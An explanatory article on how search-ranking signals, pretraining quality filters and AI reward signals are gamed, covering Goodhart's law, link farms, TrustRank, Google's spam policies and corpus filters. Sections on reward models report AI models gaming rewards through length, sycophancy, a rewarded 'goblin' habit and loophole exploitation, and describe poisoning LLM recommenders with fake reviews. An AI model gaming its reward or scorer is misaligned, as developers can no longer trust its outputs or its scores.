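# How Web Quality Signals and AI Reward Signals Are Gamed

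## What quality and reward signals are, and why they get gamed

A quality signal is a measurable feature of a text, used as a proxy for how good the text is. Search engines, the people who assemble training text for language models, and the developers who tune those models all handle more text than anyone could read. They therefore score it by proxies such as the links that point to a page, the output of a classifier, or a paid rater's choice between two answers. A reward signal is a numerical proxy that developers train a model to raise.

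Gaming means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. On the web, the practice dates from the 1990s and is usually called search spam. Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. The definition now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates that addition to May 15, 2026, and describes it as a clarification of existing rules.

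### From a web page to a model's answer

A page that reviews running shoes might earn its owner a commission on every sale. When someone searches for running shoes, a search engine orders the candidate pages by ranking signals, which include the words on each page and the links to it. PageRank, the best-known link signal, splits a page's score equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a high-scoring page with few other links is worth the most. A higher ranking brings the owner more readers and more commissions.

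The same page may also end up in a crawl, a set of pages that a program called a crawler copies as it follows links. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes an archive of such copies, and many developers use it in their pretraining corpora, the large bodies of text on which language models first train. In *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*, Vaughan (2026) reports that the month's crawl contained 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts.

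No crawler can fetch everything, so Common Crawl uses link metrics, chiefly harmonic centrality, to set priorities. A domain's score is the sum, over all other domains, of one divided by the number of link hops between the two, so a domain one hop away adds 1 and a domain three hops away adds a third. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes this metric as harder to game than PageRank, which clusters of spam pages can inflate by linking to each other. Search marketers target it anyway. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool that tracks it for about 18 million domains. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, adds that one link from a site deep in the web's core could raise a domain's score more than dozens from isolated sites.

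A quality filter then removes much of what the crawler saved. Some filters are simple rules, such as a minimum length. Others are classifiers that score how closely a page resembles writing the developer considers good. If the shoe review passes, it enters the pretraining corpus, and the model learns to predict its words. Burns cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report that found 64% of 47 language models had used some filtered version of Common Crawl. He says over 80% of GPT-3's training tokens (words or word fragments) came from Common Crawl, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is a poor guide to current models' training data.

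A page can also reach an AI answer more directly, without going through training. A generative engine is a search system that retrieves pages and writes an answer from them. Google states that its AI features fetch pages through its core ranking systems, and that the model also issues related queries, which Google calls query fan-out. A question about running shoes might set off further searches about flat feet or marathon training. Whatever raises the review in ordinary search results can therefore also help it appear in an AI answer. Burns reports preliminary figures from Brie Moreau, a search marketer, in which AI systems cited the site ranked first on Google with a probability of 46–48% and the site ranked tenth with a probability of 19–20%. This is a correlation, and the quality of the pages may explain both their rankings and their citations.

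In the last stage, raters score the model's answers rather than the page itself. They compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model on these preferences to predict which answers a rater would favour, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers use another language model, an automated judge, to compare the answers. The shoe review may have supplied the facts in an answer, but the reward model shapes the tone, the length and how confidently the model recommends a shoe.

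### Why high scores select for gaming

At each of these stages somebody keeps the high scorers and drops or demotes the rest. A simple sum shows what that does:

score = quality + gaming + noise

Here gaming means the points gained by working on the score alone, and noise means the points gained or lost by chance. Picking the highest totals favors pages that are high on all three terms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from the same sum without the gaming term, and models selection as accepting everything at or above a threshold, which is how a quality filter works.

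How the total divides depends on how much each term varies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for a score made of true reward plus independent noise, where both follow a bell curve:

expected quality above average = (score above average) × Var(quality) / Var(score)

Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and noise a variance of 1. A page that scores 5 points above average is then expected to be 4 points better than average. Now some publishers start gaming, independently of how good their pages are, which adds a variance of 3. A page 5 points above the new average is expected to be only 2.5 points better, with about 1.9 of its points coming from gaming and 0.6 from luck. The score becomes less accurate because publishers game unevenly. If they all added the same number of points, the pages would keep the same order and the only loss would be the wasted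 effort.

When the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still means a better page on average, so selecting for high scores still helps, though less than it seems to. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. When extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further becomes either useless for the goal, which the paper calls the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which it calls the strong form. Gaming plausibly produces such gaps, since most pages gain nothing from it while a few gain enormously.

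A better proxy narrows the gap, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites an earlier proof that, in any environment and for any true reward, no proxy reward is guaranteed to resist hacking unless it is trivial. A particular proxy may still hold up well under the pressure it meets in practice.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms, which often operate together.

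**Regressional.** Selecting for high scores on an imperfect measure also selects for errors that raise the score. Some of the pages with the most incoming links have them by accident, for example because thousands of sites copied a page template that contained the link. Similarly, if a developer samples a hundred answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, the model will tend to have overestimated that answer's quality. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is the mildest form. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out, if it were the only form, true reward would always keep rising with the proxy.

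The **extremal** form occurs when a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A page that mentions running shoes five times is more likely to be about them than a page that mentions them once, but a page that mentions them two hundred times is probably a list of keywords. Answer length can behave the same way. If longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, the model will score longer answers higher without limit, even after extra length stops helping. The 2022 paper reports that overlong answers were a real problem in other experiments with InstructGPT, OpenAI's set-up for training models to follow instructions. It also attributes overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy score climbs while true quality falls, mainly to the extremal form.

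In the **causal** case, the party relying on the measure acts on it directly, which breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a publisher who wants better articles might notice that good articles attract links, and then link to all its articles from the footers of its sister sites. The link count rises, but the articles don't improve. Length is again the example for reward models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model learns to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that carry no more information. Unlike in the extremal case, where some added length did improve the answer, here even small amounts don't help.

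In the **adversarial** form, another party with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this form with Campbell's law, the idea that the more weight a society puts on an indicator, the more people will try to corrupt it. They include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. The trade in links is a fair equivalent on the web. Search engines made links valuable, and Google's list of violations now includes links bought for money, swapped for goods or generated by automated programs.

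The matching case for a reward model is a language model that manipulates its own scoring. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to do this, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Some later results hint at such manipulation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of tool-use tasks on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a variant tuned by reinforcement learning, at 13.9%. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because it covers a single model family. A model can also find a loophole by chance and repeat it without having a strategy against its scorer.

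### Outside parties and the price of a point

Most gaming on the web comes from people with something to sell. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) describes commercial operators who publish fake material, such as user reviews of invented brands, on pages designed to appear in ordinary search results. A recommender built on a language model then retrieves those pages along with genuine ones. The operator succeeds when the model names the fake brand, and does this without changing the model directly.

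People who game for profit do less of it when it costs more. Suppose a filter passes every page scoring 3 or more, passing earns a publisher 10, and each point added by gaming costs 4. A page at 0.5 needs 2.5 more points, which cost 10, so its publisher breaks even. Publishers of pages between 0.5 and 3 make a profit. If each point costs 20 instead, gaming is profitable only for pages between 2.5 and 3. The table shows the results for a web whose pages are spread evenly from 0 to 5, where each page's score before gaming equals its true quality.

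| Cost per added point | Lowest score at which gaming pays | Share of all pages that pass | Share of passing pages that gamed | Average true quality of passing pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming possible | – | 40% | 0% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 50% | 20% | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 90% | 56% | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 2.5 |

At a cost of 2, the filter no longer screens anything out. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that publishers know the pass mark and face no penalty. A penalty has the same effect as a smaller prize. If the filter's operator catches half of the gamed pages and they earn nothing, the break-even point at a cost of 4 rises from 0.5 to 1.75. The cost of real improvement also matters. If it is 6 per point, publishers will game the filter when gaming costs 4 per point, but improve the page when gaming costs 20. Computer scientists call the study of such games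 strategic classification.

*Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the cost and effort of writing by hand have traditionally limited deceptive content, but that language models now produce it cheaply and at scale. In the example, machine rewriting moves a publisher down the table, and pages that were once too poor to be worth gaming become profitable.

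### Pressure from training

A model can learn to game its reward without a commercial motive or any weighing of costs, because training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, including features that nobody meant to reward. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly notes that qualities missing from an evaluation can be neglected even without a malicious agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, classifies wordiness and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) as this kind of failure.

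OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear case in ChatGPT, where use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, the reward signal meant to encourage a playful style tended to favour outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other outputs for the same tasks. OpenAI had not intended this, and the habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. The company attributes the spread to training on one condition carrying over to others, and says that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples can reinforce such a tic. This is a company's account of its own system, but it draws on access to the training runs, which outsiders lack.

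Search engines can deter a spammer by demoting the spammer's pages. Developers have no equivalent for a model that has picked up a rewarded habit, so they have to find and correct the faulty reward. OpenAI removed the signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and the goblins appeared in that model too.

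## How spammers raise a page's search ranking

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so anyone who could edit a page could change its rank. They used an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word, and gave extra weight to words that appeared often or in headings. *Link Analysis*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, gives the example of a shirt seller who wants visitors of any kind and adds the word "movie" to his page thousands of times. If that doesn't work, he searches for "movie" and copies the top result into his page. In both cases he makes the added text the same colour as the background so that visitors don't see it.

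Google's spam policies ban repeating keywords to raise a page's ranking (keyword stuffing) and hiding text for the same purpose (hidden text abuse). Their examples of hidden text include words placed behind an image, moved off the screen with a stylesheet or set in a font of size zero. A search engine can't ignore all invisible text, because legitimate pages hide text too. The policies allow menus that open on a click and text meant only for screen readers.

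Cloaking works because a search engine ranks the copy of a page that its crawler receives. The spammer's server sends the crawler one page and human visitors another, such as a travel guide for the crawler and an advertisement for discount drugs for people. Better text analysis doesn't help, since the engine is analysing a page that no visitor gets. Hackers who add pages to someone else's site also use cloaking to keep the owner from noticing. A paywall doesn't count as cloaking as long as Google can see the same full text as a subscriber.

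### PageRank and link farms

Early on, Google countered word-based spam with evidence from other people's pages. It ranked pages partly by PageRank, and it judged a page's topic partly by the words in and around the links pointing to it, which a spammer can't easily edit. The shirt seller could defeat a plain count of links by creating a million pages that each link to his shop, but PageRank gives those links little weight unless other pages link to the million pages.

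PageRank models a surfer who clicks on links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends on it in the long run:

score(p) = (1 − b)/N + b × Σ score(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages on the web, and the sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on q. The damping factor b, usually between 0.8 and 0.9, is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. A program finds the scores by giving every page the same starting value and applying the formula until the values settle, typically after 50 to 75 rounds.

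The random jumps keep small groups of pages from accumulating the whole score. *Link Analysis* describes a web of four pages in which A links to B, C and D, B links to A and D, C links to A, and D links to B and C. Without jumps, A gets a third of the total score and the other pages get two ninths each. If C's owner changes its only link to point to C itself, a surfer who reaches C never leaves, and C's share eventually rises to 100%. If the surfer jumps to a random page on a fifth of all steps, C's share is still 64%, compared with about 23% with its original link.

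A link farm uses the same trick on a larger scale. The spammer builds one target page and M supporting pages. The target links to every supporting page, and each supporting page links only back to the target. The farm needs some links from outside, or a typical search engine would never crawl it. Spammers often get these by posting comments with links on blogs and newspaper sites. Such comments may also end up in AI training data.

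Let y be the target's score and x the score that reaches it through outside links. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Each supporting page receives b·y/M from the target and (1 − b)/N from random jumps.
2. The M supporting pages together pass b times their total score back to the target, which comes to b²y + b(1 − b)M/N.
3. Adding the outside links gives y = x + b²y + b(1 − b)M/N. This leaves out the target's own share of the random jumps, which is negligible.

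Solving for y gives:

y = x/(1 − b²) + (b/(1 + b)) × (M/N)

At b = 0.85, the score from outside links is multiplied by 3.6, because the score that the target sends out keeps coming back. The second term, 0.46 × M/N, arises because every page on the web receives a share of the random jumps, so a spammer can raise the target's score by creating more pages. The table applies the formula to a target whose outside links are worth 100 times the average page's score.

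| Arrangement | Target's score, in multiples of the average page's |
|---|---|
| Outside links only | 100 |
| 1,000 supporting pages, target doesn't link back | 228 |
| 1,000 supporting pages, target links back | 820 |
| 10,000 supporting pages, target links back | 4,955 |

A search engine can look for this pattern, in which one page links to a huge number of pages that all link back to it, and delete the pages involved. Spammers then rearrange the links to get much the same effect, and according to *Link Analysis*, there is essentially no end to the variations.

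Other spammers plant or buy links on real sites instead of using a link farm. Google's list of violations includes keyword-rich links inside widgets that other sites embed, links in forum signatures, and paid articles whose link text repeats a search phrase. Google allows sites to sell links as advertising if they add a "nofollow" or "sponsored" attribute to the link's code to block ranking credit.

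### TrustRank and spam mass

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a defence that doesn't depend on the shape of the farm. They started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, and tested the idea on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. Their method had four steps:

1. **Find candidates for the trusted set.** They ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites from which a reader can reach many others.
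2. **Inspect them.** From the top 25,000 sites they removed those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the top 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had an identifiable authority behind it, such as a university, a government body or a company.
3. **Spread trust along links.** They ran PageRank in the normal direction, but with every random jump landing on one of the 178 seeds. Each site passed on 85% of its trust in equal parts to the sites it linked to, so a site received less trust the further it was from a seed and the more links its neighbours carried.
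4. **Demote sites with little trust**, or send them to a human inspector.

To test TrustRank, they sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score. The top bucket held 86 sites, the next 665, and the last 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each bucket and could classify 748 of the 1,000 as good or bad, of which 135 were spam. Among the sites they could classify, almost 20% in the second PageRank bucket were spam, as were about half in the ninth and tenth. When they re-sorted the sites by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes, the top five contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket dropped seven buckets on average.

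One author made all the judgements, and each bucket's percentage is based on at most 50 sites, so the percentages are rough. They are still evidence against the claim in *Link Analysis* that link spam can lift a page to the middle of the ranking but almost never near the top, since sites in the second bucket ranked between 87th and 751st out of 31 million.

TrustRank can also score spam pages too high and good pages too low. In Gyöngyi and colleagues' seven-page example, a spam page scores 0.13 because one good page links to it. One good page scores 0.12, and another scores zero because nothing links to it. On the real web, more than 13 million sites had no incoming links, and the method couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. Wu, Goel and Davison add in *Topical TrustRank* that a seed set may cover some topics poorly and that trust tends to favour larger communities of sites. They suggest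 dividing the seeds by topic and computing trust separately for each topic.

A spammer can beat TrustRank by getting links from trusted sites. One way is to post links on open message boards and in comment sections, so even a reputable newspaper makes a poor seed if anyone can post links on it. Another is to build a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, that also contain hidden links to spam. People link to the documentation, and the hidden links pass the credit on to the spam pages. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of sites that human editors maintained. These copies rose to the top of the candidate list in the first step, so Gyöngyi and colleagues needed the check against real directories.

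A page's spam mass estimates the share of its PageRank that comes from spam. It is (r − t)/r, where r is the page's PageRank and t is its TrustRank. A value near 1 suggests that the page is spam, and a low or negative value suggests that it isn't. For the four-page web above, with B and D as the trusted pages, *Link Analysis* calculates −0.264 for B and D, 0.229 for A and 0.186 for C, which are all too low to suggest spam.

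Under TrustRank, the supporting pages get no random jumps, so the second term of the link farm formula disappears. Spam mass therefore catches a farm with no links from the trusted part of the web, because that farm has a spam mass of 1. It can miss a farm that has such links, because the first term remains and any trust that reaches the target still circulates through the farm and counts 3.6 times.

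For simplicity, suppose outside links bring the target equal amounts of trust and PageRank. If the target has 1,000 supporting pages and outside links worth 100 average pages, its spam mass is 0.56. Tripling the outside links lowers the spam mass to 0.30. The defence therefore makes supporting pages less valuable to the spammer and trusted links more valuable.

Zhou and Pei (2009), in *Link spam target detection using page farms*, tried to improve on spam mass by measuring how the pages that contribute most to a target's PageRank are arranged. They reported better precision and recall than spam mass on a new dataset. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work live search engines use. *Link Analysis* speculates that they probably start routinely from trusted domains such as universities.

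### Taking over a reputation

Spammers can also gain trust by buying a site that already has it. When an organisation lets its domain name lapse, anyone can register the name, and links from other sites still point to it. Google bans this as expired domain abuse when the new owner's main purpose is to manipulate rankings with content of little value. Its examples are casino pages on the former site of an elementary school, affiliate pages on a former government site and medical products on the former site of a charity. This is difficult for a method like TrustRank to handle, because the links that carry the trust are real but the people who made them were recommending the previous owner's site.

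A quicker way to raise a page's ranking is to rent space on a live site. A payday lender might pay a respected publication to host a page of loan reviews, which then ranks well because of the publication's other work. Search marketers call this parasite SEO (search engine optimisation, or work on a site's ranking). It works because Google generally assumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain. This is reasonable for most new pages, which have no links or history of their own.

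### Covering more searches

A spammer can also compete for thousands of rare searches instead of one popular one. A site that combined 500 shoe models with 200 cities would have 100,000 pages, most with few competitors, and would need only an occasional visitor to each. Google calls pages for particular cities or phrases doorway abuse when they mainly funnel visitors to a single destination. Its broader ban on scaled content abuse covers large numbers of unoriginal pages that exist mainly to manipulate rankings. Spammers make such pages by swapping synonyms into text copied from other sites, translating text, stitching passages together or using generative AI. The ban applies to all these methods because it depends on the pages' purpose and value to users, and Google doesn't treat AI-written text as spam in itself.

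Users' behaviour can serve as a ranking signal too. An engine might move a result up if people click on it more often than its position would predict, so a spammer can have programs or hired workers search for a phrase and click on the page being promoted. Where ratings affect a shop's position, its owner can buy good reviews for the shop and bad ones for its competitors. Google's spam policies for web search have no entry for false clicks or false reviews, but they ban automated queries in general, including those used to check rankings.

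### Spam in product-review searches

Most of these methods cost money, which spammers often earn back through sales commissions from affiliate links. Fortune (2024) put the search optimisation business, which includes legitimate work, at $76 billion in the previous year.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year in *Is Google Getting Worse?*. In the passages that Slashdot quotes, they report that higher-ranked pages were on average more optimised, carried more affiliate marketing, and showed signs of lower text quality. Only a small portion of the product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but the majority of the search results did.

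This pattern is consistent with commissions paying for work on rankings, but it doesn't prove that affiliate links make reviews worse. A site that tests shoes carefully may also earn its income from commissions. In the comparison, the reviews that reached searchers were still far more commercial than the web's reviews as a whole.

Press coverage made the trend sound simpler than it was. The headline of 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* repeated the complaint that prompted the research. But according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*, the study concluded that Google's results seemed to have improved somewhat while it ran. Ranking updates, especially Google's, temporarily reduced spam, which then returned. The study covered only one year, so it can't settle whether search was better a decade ago. It also predates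 the anti-spam measures Google announced later in 2024, so its figures don't show how much spam appears in results today.

### Google's current policies

Google enforces its spam policies through automated systems and human review. Since May 2026, the policies have also covered AI answers. A reviewer who finds a violation can impose a manual action, a penalty that lowers the affected pages in the results or removes them. Google notifies the site's owner, who can fix the problem and ask for reconsideration. If an owner keeps evading the rules, for instance by moving banned material to a new subdomain, Google may remove more of the site or bar it from features such as Top Stories.

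The policies also prohibit things that harm visitors directly, such as malware, scams, tools that don't work as advertised, and code that disables the browser's back button. Google can act against spam that the policies don't list, and it demotes sites that receive many valid copyright complaints.

Many of the rules on ranking depend on the publisher's purpose. Buying an expired domain is legal and common, and counts as spam only when the aim is to manipulate rankings. The same page of shoe reviews may be an honest business or thin affiliation, Google's name for affiliate pages that copy the merchant's text and add nothing. Crawlers can't detect a publisher's intentions, so Google has to infer them from features of the page, which are also proxies.

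Google's site reputation policy, introduced in 2024 as the site reputation abuse policy, applies to third-party content that appears on a site mainly because of the ranking signals the site has already earned. These cases are hard to judge because no single factor decides them. Reviewers assess how far the host controls the content. They also check whether the design matches the rest of the site, whether the quality drops, who takes responsibility as author, and whether the same text appears elsewhere.

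Google gives three examples. A newspaper's coupon section, run with a partner, is probably acceptable if the paper edits it, links to it from the homepage and handles complaints. A freelancer's cooking column that has affiliate links, original interviews and a clear byline is probably acceptable too. Google would probably penalize an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business site if the article was copied from a marketplace and is missing from the site's menus.

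### The dispute in Europe

Publishers objected that the policy punished an ordinary source of income. In *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, Kirkwood (2025) describes a complaint to the European Commission by the German media company ActMeraki and a joint letter from three European publishers' associations. According to Richard Reeves, head of the Association of Online Publishers, whom she also quotes, one publisher brought its coupon work in-house as soon as Google announced the policy. Google penalized it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered. Reeves represents an industry that could lose money under the policy, but the case suggests that a reviewer can mistake a publisher's own work for hosted content.

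Google warned in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that moving the offending pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site would not resolve the problem and might look like an attempt at evasion.

According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, the Commission opened formal proceedings on November 13, 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets EU rules for the largest online platforms. The investigation concerns Article 6(12), which requires Google to offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and Article 6(5), which extends those conditions to ranking.

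The European Commission said its monitoring showed that Google was demoting news media and other publishers for hosting content from commercial partners, which the Commission considered a common and legitimate way to earn money. Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reports that Google proposed changes to the policy in May 2026. Breaching the Digital Markets Act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

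Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on August 28, announced that from August 30 manual actions under this policy would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Elsewhere, they can still demote the offending part of a site. Google also lifted its earlier penalties under the policy for European results. Its other spam rules still apply in Europe.

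Instead of applying the penalty, Google may classify the hosted section as separate from the rest of the site. Google then stops presuming that the section is as good as its host, and over time the section ranks on its own merits, so casino pages compete with other casino pages. The classification isn't automatic, and the section keeps its host's ranking signals at first. A European spammer's gain from renting space will depend largely on how often Google separates sections this way and how quickly the separation takes effect.

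The Commission and Google describe the outcome differently. According to Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy as EU fine could reach 10%*, a Commission spokesman said that Google would no longer demote press publications merely for hosting third-party content, and that the Commission would monitor how Google applies the revised policy. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that European users are just as frustrated by parasite SEO and that the company stands by its policy. ITIF, a US think tank, sides with Google in *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026).

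Both have a point, since a newspaper's coupon page can be useful to readers and also rank higher than it would anywhere else. Ranking such pages separately from their host suits these mixed cases better than a penalty, because it removes the borrowed advantage without requiring Google to prove bad intent. It also makes it more important for Google to decide correctly which pages belong to their host. A publisher can easily meet some of Google's tests with a matching template, a byline and a link from the homepage.

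## How quality filters choose training text, and what gets past them

The web crawls used to train language models contain the same spam that search engines fight. A search engine can rank a doubtful page lower and change the ranking later, but a quality filter keeps or removes the page before training. Companies often treat their filters as trade secrets, so most public knowledge comes from open corpora, whose builders publish both the text and the method. Developers have relied on four kinds of filter, often applying several in sequence.

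### Rules about form

The oldest kind of quality filter is a list of rules about what a page looks like. C4, a corpus made from a 2019 crawl, excludes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. It also excludes whole pages that are very short or that contain a banned word, the filler text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket (a common sign of code).

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested these rules while building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They trained small models that differed only in their training text and compared them on standard benchmarks. The punctuation rule helped most, but it removed about 30% of the text. To find milder rules, they compared a better and a worse version of one crawl on more than 50 statistics and looked for values that were typical of the worse one. They ended up dropping a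 page if:

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They should catch a bare list of keywords, but a spammer can get the same keywords through by putting them into sentences. Such rules also reject good writing. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic language model, shows a high-quality Arabic article that failed one of C4's rules.

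Builders also remove near-copies, which should thin out the templated pages that spammers make for one city after another. FineWeb's method breaks each page into five-word sequences and computes 112 numbers from them. Two pages agree on any one number with a probability equal to s, the share of their combined sequences that they have in common. The method groups the numbers into 14 sets of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if any whole set matches, which happens with probability:

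1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages with a 75% overlap have a 77% chance of being matched. If a spammer copies an article and replaces one word in ten with a synonym, each swap breaks up to five sequences, so the overlap falls to about 42% and the chance of a match to about 1%.

### Borrowed popularity

OpenAI instead relied on Reddit users to choose pages for WebText, the corpus used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. It kept only pages linked in a post with at least three karma, Reddit's count of users' votes. OpenAI did not have to pay for these judgements, but anyone with a few spare accounts could easily supply three votes.

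Links from other websites turned out to be a poor guide to which pages make good training text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, DCLM, that compares filters by training the same model on the text each one selects. Its main score runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers. The model scored 27.5 when trained on text filtered only by rules and duplicate removal. Keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered the score to 26.1, perhaps because people link to pages for many reasons besides their prose.

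### Resemblance to reference text

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books. Many later corpora use the same basic procedure:

1. Collect a reference set of good documents and a random sample of ordinary web pages.
2. Turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its wording or meaning.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
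4. Score every page in the crawl by how likely the classifier considers it to come from the reference set, and keep the top fraction.

Li and colleagues trained their filter on about 400,000 documents, half of them reference text, and kept the top 10% of pages. The choice of reference text greatly affected the results. In tests with a larger model, the score was 35.7 with Wikipedia as the reference text and 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's. The best score, 41.0, came from combining OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, with popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum. Reddit votes therefore still influence which pages are kept.

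*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this reference set consists mostly of instructions and question-and-answer text, with little encyclopedic prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that the classifier may therefore have learned to associate the format of a news article with low quality. A publisher who wanted a shoe review to pass this filter would do better to write it as answers to a beginner's questions.

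Computing time limits how carefully a filter can examine each page. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), scoring 15 trillion tokens with a classifier based on a language model takes about 6,000 hours on GPUs. FastText, the simple word-based classifier that Li and colleagues used, can score the same amount in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors. In Li and colleagues' comparison, fastText also selected better training text than a language model that was asked whether each document was helpful.

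### Scores for educational value

The newest of the four kinds uses a language model's ratings in place of a reference set. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. Their prompt had the model add points one at a time, starting with whether the page had any relevant information and going on to whether it was coherent, fit a school curriculum and had a clear style. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept every page that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

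FineWeb-Edu has proportionally more pages on education and history than FineWeb, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel, so its filter probably removes a lot of commercial spam simply because of its topic. The Fanar team built a similar classifier for Arabic, and it rejected some advertisements and adult content that earlier filters had missed.

Nvidia used classifiers of this type for its Nemotron-CC corpus. Other builders combine several scores. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses two fastText classifiers and a readability formula. The formula adds the number of words to the number of very short words and divides the sum by the number of sentences. Lower scores mean easier text. A five-sentence passage with 100 words, 40 of them very short, scores 28, and splitting each sentence in two lowers the score to 14.

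### What the classifiers select

Developers often assume that a classifier finds the web pages most like its reference text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an earlier version of which appeared in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, show why this is only partly true. An ideal classifier gives a page the score:

score = (frequency in reference set) / (frequency in reference set + frequency on the web)

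Suppose tutorials make up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while worked proofs make up 0.5% and 0.05%. Tutorials are four times as common as proofs in the reference set, but they score 0.67 and proofs score 0.91, because proofs are much rarer on the web. A page's score depends as much on how much it differs from ordinary web text as on how closely it resembles the reference text.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective slices of a crawl. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the filter got stricter. But for most of the reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference text itself at first, then got worse. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

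They explain this by dividing one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering kept improving the models' predictions on the top-scoring part but sharply worsened them on the bottom part, which looked more like ordinary web text. In effect, the classifier filters the reference set as well as the crawl, and the part it scores highest happens to resemble the benchmarks.

Another experiment used a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1% of the crawl, filtered using the same set as the reference, reached 53.8%.

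They also proposed a stricter test of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should do better even at predicting the dirtier one. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents. It didn't hold for datasets ranked by classifier score, so they concluded that the classifier's scores reflect style and subject more than cleanliness. They recommend using such filters to remove bad text in bulk, not to pick out a tiny subset of the best text.

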